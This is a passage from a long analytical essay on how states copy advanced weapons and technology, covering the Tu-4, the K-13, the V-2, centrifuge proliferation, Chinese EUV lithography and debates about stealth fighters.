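The captured bombers also came without the equipment needed to mass-produce them, so the plant at Kazan had to install its own templates, machine tools and jigs (which hold parts in position during assembly). Thousands of workers had to learn new skills. During the war, Soviet factories had built about 33,000 Il-2 ground attack aircraft with a largely unskilled workforce, but the Il-2 was a simpler aircraft than the B-29.

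The Tu-4's builders copied even a repair patch on the fuselage and the exact colours of the interior. Kerber told Hardesty that the team copied such details so that the secret police could not accuse it of ignoring Stalin's order. This suggests that the builders acted more from fear than from ignorance, although Western stories often make them sound as if they copied without thinking.

### Which parts they copied and which they replaced

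Stalin accepted several departures from the original. The choices varied with what Soviet industry could already do:

| Part | What the Soviet team did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Copied the shape and changed the sheet thicknesses | Soviet mills could not roll American sizes |
| Engines | Fitted the Soviet ASh-73TK | Soviet factories already built engines from the same American family |
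| Guns | Fitted 23 mm cannon in place of half-inch machine guns | The Soviet Union already had a gun that fired a heavier shell |
| Remote gun controls | Copied them | The gunners sat in a pressurised cabin and had to aim the guns from a distance |
| Large tyres | Tried to buy them in the West | Soviet industry could not make them |

The engine is the best example of absorptive capacity. Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years and developed their own versions, so the designer Arkadiy Shvetsov could offer a 2,300-horsepower engine without copying the B-29's Wright R-3350, which produced 2,200. He still took the parts he found most useful. FAS says his engine kept the B-29's turbocompressor, which supplies air to the engine at high altitude, and its heat-resistant bearings.

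More surprisingly, a team under Ivan Toropov managed to copy the remote gun controls, which Western observers and, at first, Tupolev had thought beyond Soviet ability. The controls used analogue computers to aim the turrets and contained circuits and switches new to Soviet industry. Yet the Soviet Union could not make the aircraft's tyres. *An American in Moscow*, an article from Ingenium, Canada's national science museums, reports that Soviet buyers tried to get B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes abroad in 1946. This astonished Western experts who had dismissed a newspaper report that a copy was under way.

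The Soviets had other relevant experience. Tupolev's deputy on the project, Dmitry Markov, had worked on Soviet adaptations of an aircraft by the American manufacturer Vultee. The regiment that received Ramp Tramp already flew 32 American bombers of three other types. The Soviet Union had also led the world in building large bombers in the 1930s, before the German invasion forced it to concentrate on smaller aircraft. A country without engine factories, sheet mills or structural engineers could have studied the same three B-29s and learned very little about how to build one.

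### The trials

The team had a full-size mock-up by late summer 1946. A passenger version, the Tu-70, flew that November with the wings and tail of the dismantled B-29. The first Tu-4 left the Kazan factory on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May, 23 months after Stalin's order. On 3 August three Tu-4s flew over a Moscow air show. Western observers assumed these were the three missing B-29s until the Tu-70 flew past behind them.

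Testing continued through 1949 and revealed many faults. Engines overheated, propellers ran out of control and de-icing equipment failed. One pilot had to land on a single main wheel because the rest of the landing gear would not extend fully. Another ordered his crew to bail out when an engine caught fire. Nine of the eleven had jumped before the flames died down, and he landed safely.

Some of these problems had little to do with copying. The B-29's engines had overheated in its early service, and the captured aircraft still had many of the design's early faults. Boeing and the US Army Air Forces could keep fixing them, but the Soviet engineers had only the bombers that landed in 1944. Thieves who copy a product still in development get the version that exists at the time, including faults its makers may soon correct.

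The Tu-4 became fully operational between 1948 and 1949. By 1950 nine regiments had 32 Tu-4s each, or 288 in total, which agrees with Boyne's figure of more than 270. Russian sources cited by FAS put the whole fleet at 847 aircraft by the end of production in 1952, and Smithsonian magazine puts it at 845. Outsiders at first doubted that the Soviet Union could copy the bomber, but they then overestimated the fleet, with Western estimates at the time as high as about 1,300.

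### Whether the copy was worth the effort

The main criticism of the Tu-4 is that its design was old. The B-29 had entered combat in June 1944, about five years before the Soviet air force had its copy in quantity. The Tu-4 could reach cities such as New York and Chicago only on a one-way flight. Losses of American B-29s in the Korean War showed how vulnerable such bombers had become to jet fighters. A Soviet jet bomber, the Tu-16, began to replace the Tu-4 in 1954, so the national effort to copy the B-29 had produced a bomber that spent roughly five years in front-line service.

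But a Soviet design might have arrived even later. According to Ingenium, the Soviet bomber command did not expect a long-range heavy bomber of its own until the early 1950s. If that means 1950 to 1953, the copy saved between one and four years. This estimate is rough, because new aircraft often run late and Stalin cancelled the 64, the only real comparison. Tupolev may also have been right that his bomber would have performed better, but he would still have needed modern radar, bombsights and gun controls, and the B-29 provided working examples of all three.

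Boyne's further claim, that without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union could not have delivered its nuclear weapons for many years, seems too strong. A Tu-4 first dropped an atomic bomb in October 1951, more than two years after the first Soviet nuclear test, so waiting for a Soviet-designed bomber in 1952 or 1953 would have delayed this by a year or two.

The project's effect on industry may have mattered more than the aircraft. Boyne thinks it brought every part of Soviet aviation up to date, down to the smallest supplier. Hardesty largely agrees, though he adds that the industry remained behind its American rival. He also says that Sergei Korolev later used Tupolev's way of managing suppliers in the Soviet space programme. Neither historian measures the effect, and any large bomber project would have taught the factories something. Copying probably taught them more, because a designer with weak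 suppliers normally avoids asking for what they can't make. Tupolev had far less freedom to do so, and his suppliers had to learn to make the B-29's plastics, electronics and alloys.

In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, the Tu-4 project was a form of research that increased the Soviet Union's absorptive capacity. If the United States had handed over 800 B-29s, the Soviet Union would have had a bomber force much sooner, but the people in its factories would have learned much less.

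### Copying the Sidewinder

The Sidewinder is a short-range missile that steers towards the heat of an enemy aircraft. A small team led by the physicist William McLean developed it at a US Navy test station at China Lake, California, largely from parts the Navy already had or could adapt. Heat from the target's engine passes through the missile's transparent nose onto a spinning mirror, which reflects it onto a light-sensitive cell. As the mirror turns to follow the heat, the missile moves its fins to steer towards where the target will be. One of its engineers said it had seven vacuum tubes and only five moving parts in flight, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Sidewinder*.

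The Americans took nine years to get this simple missile from sketch to service. McLean sketched the idea in 1947. The first 12 missiles fired at a target missed, and the first success came in September 1953. Young (2021), in *Freedom's "Flying Snake"*, records that the Navy approved production in March 1955 and had the missile on its aircraft carriers in July 1956. Six of the nine years went into finding a design that worked, and a copier with a finished example can skip that work.

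Fighting between Taiwan and China in 1958 gave the Soviet Union a chance to copy the American Sidewinder missile. The United States rushed Sidewinders to Taiwan that August, and Taiwanese pilots first used them in combat on 24 September, according to The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait*. One missile hit a Chinese MiG-17 but failed to explode, and the pilot flew home with it stuck in his aircraft. Missilery.info, a reference site on Soviet missiles, also describes a Sidewinder that landed in a rice field. It dates the landing to early 1958, which must be wrong if Taiwan had no Sidewinders until August.

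Accounts differ on how readily China shared the captured Sidewinder. According to The National Interest's *FACT*, China quickly forwarded the missile to the Soviet Union. But the historians Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, list China's failure to hand over a captured Sidewinder among the causes of worsening nuclear relations between the two countries. Both accounts may be partly right. China seems to have supplied parts from several missiles but stalled on handing over the heat-seeking head, which Soviet engineers needed most.

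The Soviet government ordered a copy in late November 1958 and gave the work to Toropov, who had reproduced the B-29's gun controls. His bureau called it the K-13. These are the main dates for both copies:

| Stage | Tu-4 | K-13 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reaches the Soviet Union | July 1944 | Late 1958 |
| Order to copy | June 1945 | November 1958 |
| First flight or launch | May 1947 | March 1959 |
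| Start of mass production | 1947 | February 1960 |
| Service | 1948 to 1949 | 1960 to 1962 |

The K-13 first flew about four months after the order, compared with 23 months for the Tu-4. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the earliest launches did not test the guidance, and the first shot with a working seeker came in October 1959. The date the missile entered service is also debatable. The Soviet Union formally accepted it in March 1962, more than three years after the order, but the requirement had grown by then. Trials had shown that the missile could reach further if its power supply lasted longer, so the accepted version, the K-13A, had a modified gas generator. The original K-13 had already been in mass production for two years.

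According to Missilery.info, Toropov's engineers kept the Sidewinder's layout and main dimensions but gave the K-13 a heavier warhead and a different solid-fuel motor. Soviet industry could not make the American propellant, and two institutes competed to design a seeker modelled on the American one. Like the Tu-4, the K-13 copied an American design overall, but the components that were hardest to make were partly Soviet.

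The K-13 may not have been purely a copy of captured hardware either. According to Smithsonian magazine, Soviet engineers worked from stolen plans and even kept the American part numbers. Young also says that Soviet espionage gave North Vietnam the missile's full specifications. Plans would have been especially useful for the tolerances and materials that engineers could not easily work out from damaged missiles. The speed of the K-13 project is therefore weaker evidence of what engineers can learn from hardware alone than it first appears, though nobody seems to know how much the plans contributed.

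One of the Soviet engineers called the captured missile "a university of missile design". Missilery.info describes two of the lessons. Small notched wheels on the tail fins spin in the airflow and act as gyroscopes, which stops the missile rolling without a separate control system. The steering needs no conventional autopilot because it responds to the force of the air on the fins. Soviet designers later used the spinning wheels on other light missiles. Engineers can learn such techniques by looking at a finished object and, once they understand them, use them in other designs.

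The K-13 seems to have performed about as poorly as the original Sidewinder. Missilery.info credits it with shooting down 16 American aircraft in 46 launches over Vietnam in 1966, a success rate of 35%. Young puts the Sidewinder's rate at roughly 10 to 15% by late 1968. These figures do not show that the copy was better, because the two missiles had different targets and each side counted its own victories. In the 1971 war with Pakistan, Indian MiG-21 pilots made only two of their ten claimed kills with the K-13. The War Zone describes serious shortcomings in both the Soviet missile and the early Sidewinders.

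Improving the K-13 took longer than copying the original. In the late 1960s a Soviet bureau began work on the K-13M, with a cooled seeker that could detect fainter heat. By then Soviet specialists had newer American missiles from Vietnam to study and a decade of experience with the K-13. The K-13M passed its tests in 1973.

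## Hiring the experts and buying the machines

A government that has stolen a design or captured a finished weapon can get the missing skill by recruiting people who have it or by buying equipment that does the skilled part of the work. Many programmes have tried both.

### German engineers and the V-2

The German V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile. At the end of the Second World War, the United States took most of its leading designers, including Wernher von Braun, and the Soviet Union got less senior staff and much of the remaining factory equipment. Boris Chertok, a Soviet control engineer, went to Germany in 1945 to collect what he could. He recalled in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* that his emissaries slipped into the American zone to recruit top specialists but had little success.

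The Soviet engineers therefore learned from the Germans they could get. Chertok's memoirs, *Rockets and People*, describe how his institute for control systems became part of a larger one, the Institute Nordhausen, with Sergei Korolev as chief designer. In October 1946 Soviet troops moved the most useful German specialists to the Soviet Union, mostly without giving them a choice.

A year later the Soviet Union launched about eleven V-2s from a new test range, and its engineers needed German help to fire them. Only about half reached the target area, and one veered as far as 180 kilometres off course, according to War on the Rocks. Two of the Germans, Kurt Magnus and Johannes Hoch, found that vibration was drowning out the signals from the gyroscopes and added a filter. The engineers could not have learned this from the drawings, which showed how the rocket should work but not why a particular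 one had gone wrong.

The Soviet copy, the R-1, contained only parts made in the Soviet Union. Zak, in *R-1 rocket*, dates its first test launch to 1948, but its builders did not perfect it until 1950, five years after the German surrender. That is longer than Khariton's team took to copy the atomic bomb, even though the rocket engineers had complete rockets and people who had worked on them. Part of the delay was political, since Stalin approved the test launches only in July 1947. Materials caused much of the rest. Chertok counted the types of material in the German rocket and how many of them Soviet industry could match in 1947:

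| Material | Types in the V-2 | Types Soviet industry could match |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 86 | 32 |
| Non-ferrous metals | 59 | 21 |
| Non-metals, such as rubber, seals and insulation | 87 | 48 |

Soviet industry could match 101 of the 232 types, or 44%. German engineers could explain what a seal had to withstand, but Soviet industry still needed a factory able to make it.

By 1950, the R-1's range and accuracy were too poor for it to be much use as a weapon. According to War on the Rocks, its main value was the experience Soviet engineers gained by building it. The German group, led by Helmut Gröttrup and housed on an island in Lake Seliger, proposed an alternative with thinner tank walls and generally better performance, but the Soviet side rejected it. The Germans had helped copy the V-2, but Korolev's own bureau designed the R-1's successors.

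### Khan and the centrifuge

Two men who changed countries did much to spread the uranium centrifuge. The first was Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist whom the Soviet Union captured in the Second World War and put to work on centrifuges with a group of German scientists. He could not take any papers when the Soviets released him in 1956, but he rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. His work became a basis for the centrifuges of URENCO, a uranium enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up in the early 1970s.

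The second was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of URENCO from 1972 to 1975. His job included translating German design documents, and he had access to the enrichment plant. In 1976 he took charge of a centrifuge programme in Pakistan, and by the mid-1980s the programme was making highly enriched uranium. Dennis cautions that accounts of what Khan learned at URENCO rest largely on news reports.

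Khan brought home copied centrifuge designs, a few years' experience around the machines and a good knowledge of which European firms made the parts. Knowing the suppliers may have been as valuable as having the designs, because Pakistan could not make the special steels and electrical equipment that centrifuges need, and Khan's organisation bought them abroad. He was not an experienced centrifuge designer, and his staff still needed years to get large numbers of the machines running, but they had far less to work out than a team that started with drawings alone.

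Iran apparently hired a specialist for a narrower task. Dennis cites reports that Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist, taught Iranian engineers how to make the electronics for fast-acting detonators. Danilenko has said he is not a nuclear physicist. If the reports are right, Iran bought lessons in one difficult skill, which is much easier than hiring a whole weapons laboratory. Dennis adds that Iran could not be sure a finished device would work without testing one.

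### Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

China is trying to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine with the help of former employees of the Dutch company ASML. Lithography machines use light to print a chip's pattern onto silicon, and the ones that use EUV light print the finest patterns. Only ASML sells EUV machines, for about $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. They are among the most complicated machines in the world. Lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Mirrors that take months to make then focus the light.

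Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year. Former ASML engineers, some using false names, had built the machine, which produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that reverse engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. China had begun a drive in 2019 to recruit semiconductor experts from abroad, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

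The laboratory also uses parts from older ASML machines and second-hand components, sometimes bought through intermediaries that hide the buyer. About 100 recent graduates, each filmed by a camera, take parts apart and reassemble them, and earn a bonus when they succeed. The laboratory seems to be making the recordings to turn practical skill into explicit knowledge that other workers can study.

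However, ASML's former employees know only part of what goes into its machines. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) notes that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers and that each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. The German company Zeiss makes the optics, and an ASML engineer may know how a mirror should perform without knowing how Zeiss polishes it. The British veterans of Los Alamos had the same problem with bomb components. Reuters' sources say that the Chinese prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because its builders have struggled to get comparable optics.

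The same weakness affects Chinese versions of an older type of machine, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese DUV machine contains projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

By August 2026 the Shenzhen prototype had not yet exposed a silicon wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Chinese teams were also working on better light sources, and one at the Harbin Institute of Technology had reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. In October a Shanghai company, Langdao Silex, unveiled a source that it said was 90% Chinese-made, but Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put its output at 15 watts. Each wafer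 needs a certain amount of light, so a 15-watt source would take 40 times as long as a 600-watt one to expose it, all else being equal.

Forecasts vary a lot, partly because they are for different milestones. The Chinese government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Low and colleagues forecast large-scale commercial use between 2037 and 2039, 12 to 14 years after the 2025 prototype, based on how long ASML took. Several experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) also doubt that China can develop a commercially viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade other countries that export restrictions are pointless.

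The late 2030s seem a reasonable guess for commercial production, though China could get there sooner. ASML took 18 years to get from a working prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019, but it had to find out which approaches worked. For example, it tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before settling on tin, and China can go straight to tin. But Chinese suppliers have less experience than ASML's had. *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 快科技, reports a November 2026 interview in which ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, put China 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chipmaking. He had given the same range in 2024. He is not a neutral judge, but if he was right both times, China has not narrowed the gap in two years.

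### Equipment without enough skilled staff

Chinese chipmakers have done far better with machines they bought. Low and colleagues report that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could use ASML's DUV machines without first learning how to build one. It exposes each wafer several times to make chips that would be easier to make with EUV machines.

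SMIC also needed people who knew how to run an advanced chip factory, and it hired some. Low and colleagues credit much of its rise to Liang Mong Song, who had worked at its rivals TSMC and Samsung, and to the engineers he brought with him. A chipmaker can buy a lithography machine without knowing how to build one, but its own engineers must still fit the machine into a long production process and work out which step has gone wrong when a chip fails.

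Iraq had fewer such people when it tried to build a bomb in the 1980s. It imported machine tools, furnaces and electrical equipment, and built calutrons, which use powerful magnets to separate the types of uranium. The United States had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project. They suited a secret programme because the basic design was public and much of the equipment had ordinary industrial uses. But Iraqi engineers had trouble making them work reliably, and by the Gulf War of 1991 they had produced far too little enriched uranium for a bomb.

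Calutrons were slow even with skilled operators. After a year of running them, the United States had enough uranium for only the Hiroshima bomb, and would not have had enough for another until January 1946. Dennis thinks Iraq might have built a bomb eventually but could never have built many this way. He also thinks foreign intelligence agencies misjudged the programme because they did not know how skilled the Iraqis were. The agencies expected Iraq to start with the methods other countries had reached, not to repeat the Manhattan Project.

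Iraq's centrifuge work sped up after it hired outside experts. From 1988, German engineers who had worked on URENCO's technology sold Iraq drawings and advice, and one of them later supplied finished carbon-fibre rotors, the part that spins. Iraq had a test centrifuge running by 1990. It was still far from having a plant with thousands of machines, and the war ended the programme before anyone could find out whether Iraq could build one. Still, a few experienced people seem to have achieved more in two years than a much larger purchase of equipment had in most of a decade.

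Libya tried to buy almost everything it needed to make nuclear weapons. Khan's network, which by then was selling Pakistan's technology abroad, apparently promised it a complete production system, including equipment to machine uranium or plutonium. Libya ordered parts for thousands of centrifuges and received drawings of a bomb, but it had no working enrichment plant when it gave up the programme in December 2003.

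Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the complete system. The country had a record of buying sophisticated Western weapons that nobody in its armed forces could operate. Khan would probably have had to supply the staff as well, and Libya would then have depended on him to keep the plant running. He could also have sold Libya faulty equipment, and without experts it might not have noticed.

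Capable buyers can depend on their suppliers too. Tom's Hardware describes a bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, that would stop ASML from servicing machines already installed at the main Chinese chipmakers. Some of these companies have prepared by hiring outside engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market. Unlike Libya, which would have had to start from nothing, they have years of experience with the machines and may be able to keep them running.

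### Whether foreign help speeds up nuclear programmes

Political scientists have compared many countries to find out whether foreign help generally makes a difference. Carnegie (2010), introducing a discussion of two books on the subject, said that countries pursuing nuclear weapons rarely develop their programmes alone. Matthew Kroenig, who wrote one of the books, has made the best-known statistical case that such help matters.

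In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) assembled data on "sensitive nuclear assistance" between 1951 and 2000. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* gives his definition as state-sponsored transfers of weapons designs, weapons-grade material or the facilities that produce it. Using statistical models that compared countries over time and allowed for differences such as industrial capacity and military threats, he found that countries that received this assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. So were countries with greater capacity of their own. One of his examples is Israel, which received French help from 1959 to 1965. It probably had its first weapon by 1967, according to *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2010).

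Countries that badly want the bomb are also the ones that look for help, which makes the effect of help hard to measure. Suppose that 20 countries out of 100 want a bomb, that 10 of those 20 get foreign help, and that five countries succeed with help and five without. If researchers compare all 100 countries, 50% of those with help get the bomb, compared with about 6% of those without. If they compare only the 20 that wanted one, the success rate is 50% either way, so the help made no difference. Kroenig's controls for threats and capacity partly address this problem, but nobody has a good measure of determination. Only about ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so a few doubtful cases can also change the result.

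Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, argued the opposite in a 2013 chapter called *Stop Helping Me*. Among countries with nuclear weapons programmes, he compared the progress of those with and without sensitive assistance. The countries with assistance did not generally do better, and some seem to have done worse. Montgomery's explanation relies partly on tacit knowledge. A country can import machines faster than its engineers can learn to use them, and badly run governments are especially likely to buy equipment instead of building a competent organisation. Libya fits this explanation very well. But his comparison is also biased, because a weak programme may seek more help because it is struggling.

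In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries. He found that most of the programmes had succeeded without much foreign help, often with small teams and ordinary machine tools. Kemp concluded that many developing countries could now build simple centrifuges by themselves, and that export controls cannot reliably stop them.

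Kemp's history is probably better evidence on this narrow question than either statistical study, because it looks at what engineers actually did. But it does not show that they worked without outside knowledge. Zippe's reports from Virginia were public, and many of the successful countries were already industrialised. On industrialisation, Kemp replies that skills and tools that were advanced in 1960 are now common. His argument also covers only the production of fissile material, so a country would still have to design and build the bomb.

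Kroenig's result may apply less to thieves than to countries with a willing supplier. French engineers worked in Israel for years and could answer questions, whereas a thief with only a stolen file has no one to ask. Kroenig's definition also leaves out some important transfers of skill. In a review of Kroenig's book, Wellerstein notes that the definition excludes British participation in the Manhattan Project, even though the United States accepted that this would lead to a British bomb.

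Iran's experience supports Montgomery and Kemp more than Kroenig. It bought centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's network in 1987 but did not begin enriching uranium on an industrial scale until 2007. Iran worked under sanctions and paused the programme, so engineering difficulty does not explain the whole 20-year gap. Even so, several countries in Kemp's history built working centrifuges in a few years without a supplier, and their engineers understood the machines because they had designed them.

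## How much theft has helped, and whether complex weapons are harder to copy

When Soviet engineers copied the atomic bomb, the B-29 and the Sidewinder, spies had to carry documents out by hand. Hackers can now steal whole archives, but modern weapons are much more complicated. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two brothers who study military technology, argue that the added complexity outweighs the easier theft, so copying an advanced weapon saves less time and money than it did a century ago. Economists have studied how much stolen knowledge helps an economy as a whole, and their best evidence comes from the files of East Germany's spies.

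### Why complexity might protect a weapon

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, challenge the common belief that a rising power can let its rivals pay for research and then copy the results cheaply. They argue that copying is worthwhile only if the copier can easily get the skills and factories it needs, and if the innovator's know-how spreads before the weapon becomes obsolete. They think both conditions held before the First World War and that the growing complexity of weapons has since undermined them.

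Their argument begins with the number of ways a weapon can fail. By their count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. If one part in 10,000 has a hidden flaw, an aircraft with 300 parts will probably have none, but one with 300,000 will have about 30. Parts can also interfere with each other. Any n parts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 44,850 pairs for 300 parts and about 45 billion for 300,000. Most pairs don't interact, but the designers must find the ones that do. The counts are rough, since the Soviet team that dismantled a B-29, an aircraft of the 1940s, found 105,000 parts, more than the count for the 1950s.

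Mauro Gilli said in an interview with Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat that a perfectly made component can corrode faster because of its electrochemical reaction with the part next to it. A copier who replaces one metal with a local alloy could create this problem without noticing. Gilli added that stolen designs may be incomplete or out of date, and may not explain how to fit the whole system together.

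Software has multiplied the number of possible faults in a weapon. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-22 has 1.7 million. *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) describes 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as a relatively small error rate. At that rate, the F-22's programmers would have had about 10,000 defects to find.

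Small errors also matter more than they used to. A stealth aircraft's shape and coating send very little of a radar's signal back to the radar, but three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil this effect.

Gilli and Gilli argue that the expertise needed to prevent such failures has become more specialised. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business, because it had learned most of what it needed from building cars. Experience building modern cars is of little use in making stealth fighters. They say the hardest jobs in submarine design require a doctorate and at least ten years of experience.

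They give a Soviet example of a thief that lacked the right equipment. The spy ring run by John Walker, a US Navy officer, helped the Soviet Union learn how the Americans made their quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make such propellers. The example is somewhat weakened by the fact that the Soviet Union was able to buy suitable machines, illegally, from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine in the early 1980s.

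Finally, much of the expertise is tacit, and no single person has all of it. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth attack aircraft, while more than 6,000 have worked on the newer F-35. A defector from the F-35 programme could explain only a small part of the aircraft. Even the original maker can lose this kind of knowledge. The United States repeatedly failed to reproduce Fogbank, a secret material it had made for nuclear warheads in the 1980s, because it had kept few records and almost everyone who knew the process had left. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million. Poor record-keeping was part of the problem, however, and a spy who had copied good records in the 1980s might have had less trouble.

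### The Dreadnought and the F-22

Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two rising powers that tried to match the best weapon of their time. One tried to match Dreadnought, a British battleship commissioned in 1906 whose speed and many heavy guns made every existing battleship obsolete. The other tried to match the F-22, an American fighter that entered service in 2005 and combined stealth with sensors and engines that no other fighter could equal.

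| | Germany and the Dreadnought | China and the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience at the start | Slightly more than ten years of serious warship building | Combat aircraft based on Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s |
| Foreign knowledge | Limited, and the navy ignored much of it | Stolen files, a crashed F-117, Russian licences and foreign engineers |
| Military spending | Doubled between 1890 and 1916 | Rose about tenfold between 1991 and 2017 |
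| Result | Comparable ships within three to five years | A stealth fighter in service in 2017, still inferior to the F-22 |

Germany succeeded although its navy made the job harder. Admiral Tirpitz, who led the naval programme, feared that more capable ships would cost too much and lose him political support. German yards had known about the all-big-gun battleship since 1903 but kept drawing obsolete designs until late 1905. Tirpitz also obstructed research on turbines. Yet by 1910 or 1911 even German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines, and Krupp's six-inch armour was about as good as British eight-inch armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, according to the figures Gilli and Gilli use. Hit rates also depend on crews and visibility, so the evidence on turbines and armour is more useful.

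Access to foreign secrets did not let China build a stealth fighter quickly. China obtained an F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999, and in 2007, 2009 and 2011 its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. China's J-20 stealth fighter project began in the late 1990s, but the aircraft did not enter service until 2017.

By 2019 the J-20 had several apparent weaknesses. Its sides and rear reflected too much radar. Its canards, small wings in front of the main ones, helped control the aircraft but made it easier to detect from ahead. Above all, China could not make the engine it wanted. It spent some $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, but the engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and in 2018 the engineers reportedly still did not know why. The J-20 flew with Russian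 engines or older Chinese ones, neither of which could keep it above the speed of sound efficiently.

China had similar trouble with less advanced aircraft. In 2004 it broke a licensing agreement with Russia and began building its own version of the Su-27 fighter. At one point, the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with every 400 hours for the Su-27's engines. The J-15, a copy of another Russian fighter, could carry only half its fuel or four missiles when taking off from a carrier's ramp.

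### How far the two cases support the argument

Comparing two cases cannot separate the effect of complexity from the effects of their other differences. Gilli and Gilli rate Germany's ability to build battleships as low, but Krupp already made excellent steel and the German chemical industry made better propellant for shells. China had no equivalent company in jet engines. Germany may therefore have caught up quickly because it was already strong in the industries that mattered. The Gillis' theory partly accounts for this, since it holds that simpler weapons allowed a country to use skills from its other industries.

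A bigger problem is that the gap between the J-20 and the F-22 does not measure how much theft helped. The F-22 took about 20 years from the start of the project to entering service, and the J-20 took about as long, so Gilli and Gilli conclude that copying saved China little time. But American designers started with decades of work on advanced fighters and stealth, while China's started with old Soviet designs. Without stolen information, China might have taken 25 or 35 years, or produced a much worse aircraft in 20. Nobody knows which, so the J-20 is weak evidence of how much theft narrowed the gap, even though it did not close it.

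The cost comparison has the same weakness. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20, against $143 million for an F-22. They describe the saving as 14 to 20%, but these prices give a saving of 16 to 30%. The price also depends on Chinese wages and the size of the production run, which are unrelated to copying.

Their most striking evidence is that even the United States could not cheaply copy its own fighter. It stopped making the F-22 in 2011, and six years later the Air Force estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion, about a quarter of what the original fleet had cost to buy. This is good evidence that having the drawings is not enough to build an aircraft, though the cost of a restart also includes ordinary things such as new tooling and replacement suppliers.

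Robert Farley, a professor who debated the article with the Gillis, objected that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that second place may be worth little in a contest between stealth aircraft and the radars used to detect them. They also pointed out that stealth had spread slowly. A Soviet physicist published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962, and American engineering professors had published technical details since the 1980s, yet no other country had fielded an equivalent of the F-22. Their reply is a good answer to the question of whether China would beat the United States in the air, but a fighter that loses to an F-22 could still defeat the older aircraft that many other air forces fly.

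The political scientist Michael Horowitz had earlier warned that military technology could become more "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products, because armed forces could quickly reverse-engineer each other's systems. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis' article in *Correspondence* (2019), which includes the Gillis' reply. Horowitz's warning and the Gillis' thesis may each be right about different technologies. A thief can run a stolen commercial program on an ordinary computer, but a fighter's flight control software works only with the wings, engines and sensors it was written for, so a thief who stole the code would still have to build the aircraft.

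Mauro Gilli told Gady that the most common objection was the simpler one that a country with enough political will finds a way. He answered that China had worked on this type of jet engine since the 1980s, had invested more than $20 billion in the previous decade and still had engines that blew up on the ground. His answer can now be checked against later events.

### Chinese fighters and engines since 2019

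China has made clear progress on engines. It displayed J-20s with Chinese engines at the 2021 Zhuhai air show, and photographs from 2023 appeared to show one flying with the WS-15, the more powerful engine intended for it. This supports those who said China would succeed, but the progress took about 40 years from China's first work on such engines. A flight also does not prove that an engine is durable, as the short-lived engines in China's version of the Su-27 showed.

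In November 2024 China showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, at Zhuhai, according to Defence Security Asia's *Stolen Wings?*. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, thought it clearly resembled the F-35. EurAsian Times' *"Clear Copy" Of F-35!* quotes Collin Koh, an analyst in Singapore, who cautioned that Chinese secrecy keeps outsiders from knowing for certain how well the J-35A performs. In 2018 the Gillis wrote of a Chinese drone that an aircraft's shape reveals little about its sensors and software. The J-35A's resemblance to the F-35 is therefore weak evidence that China has matched it, but it is also hard to show that China has failed without knowing what is inside the aircraft.

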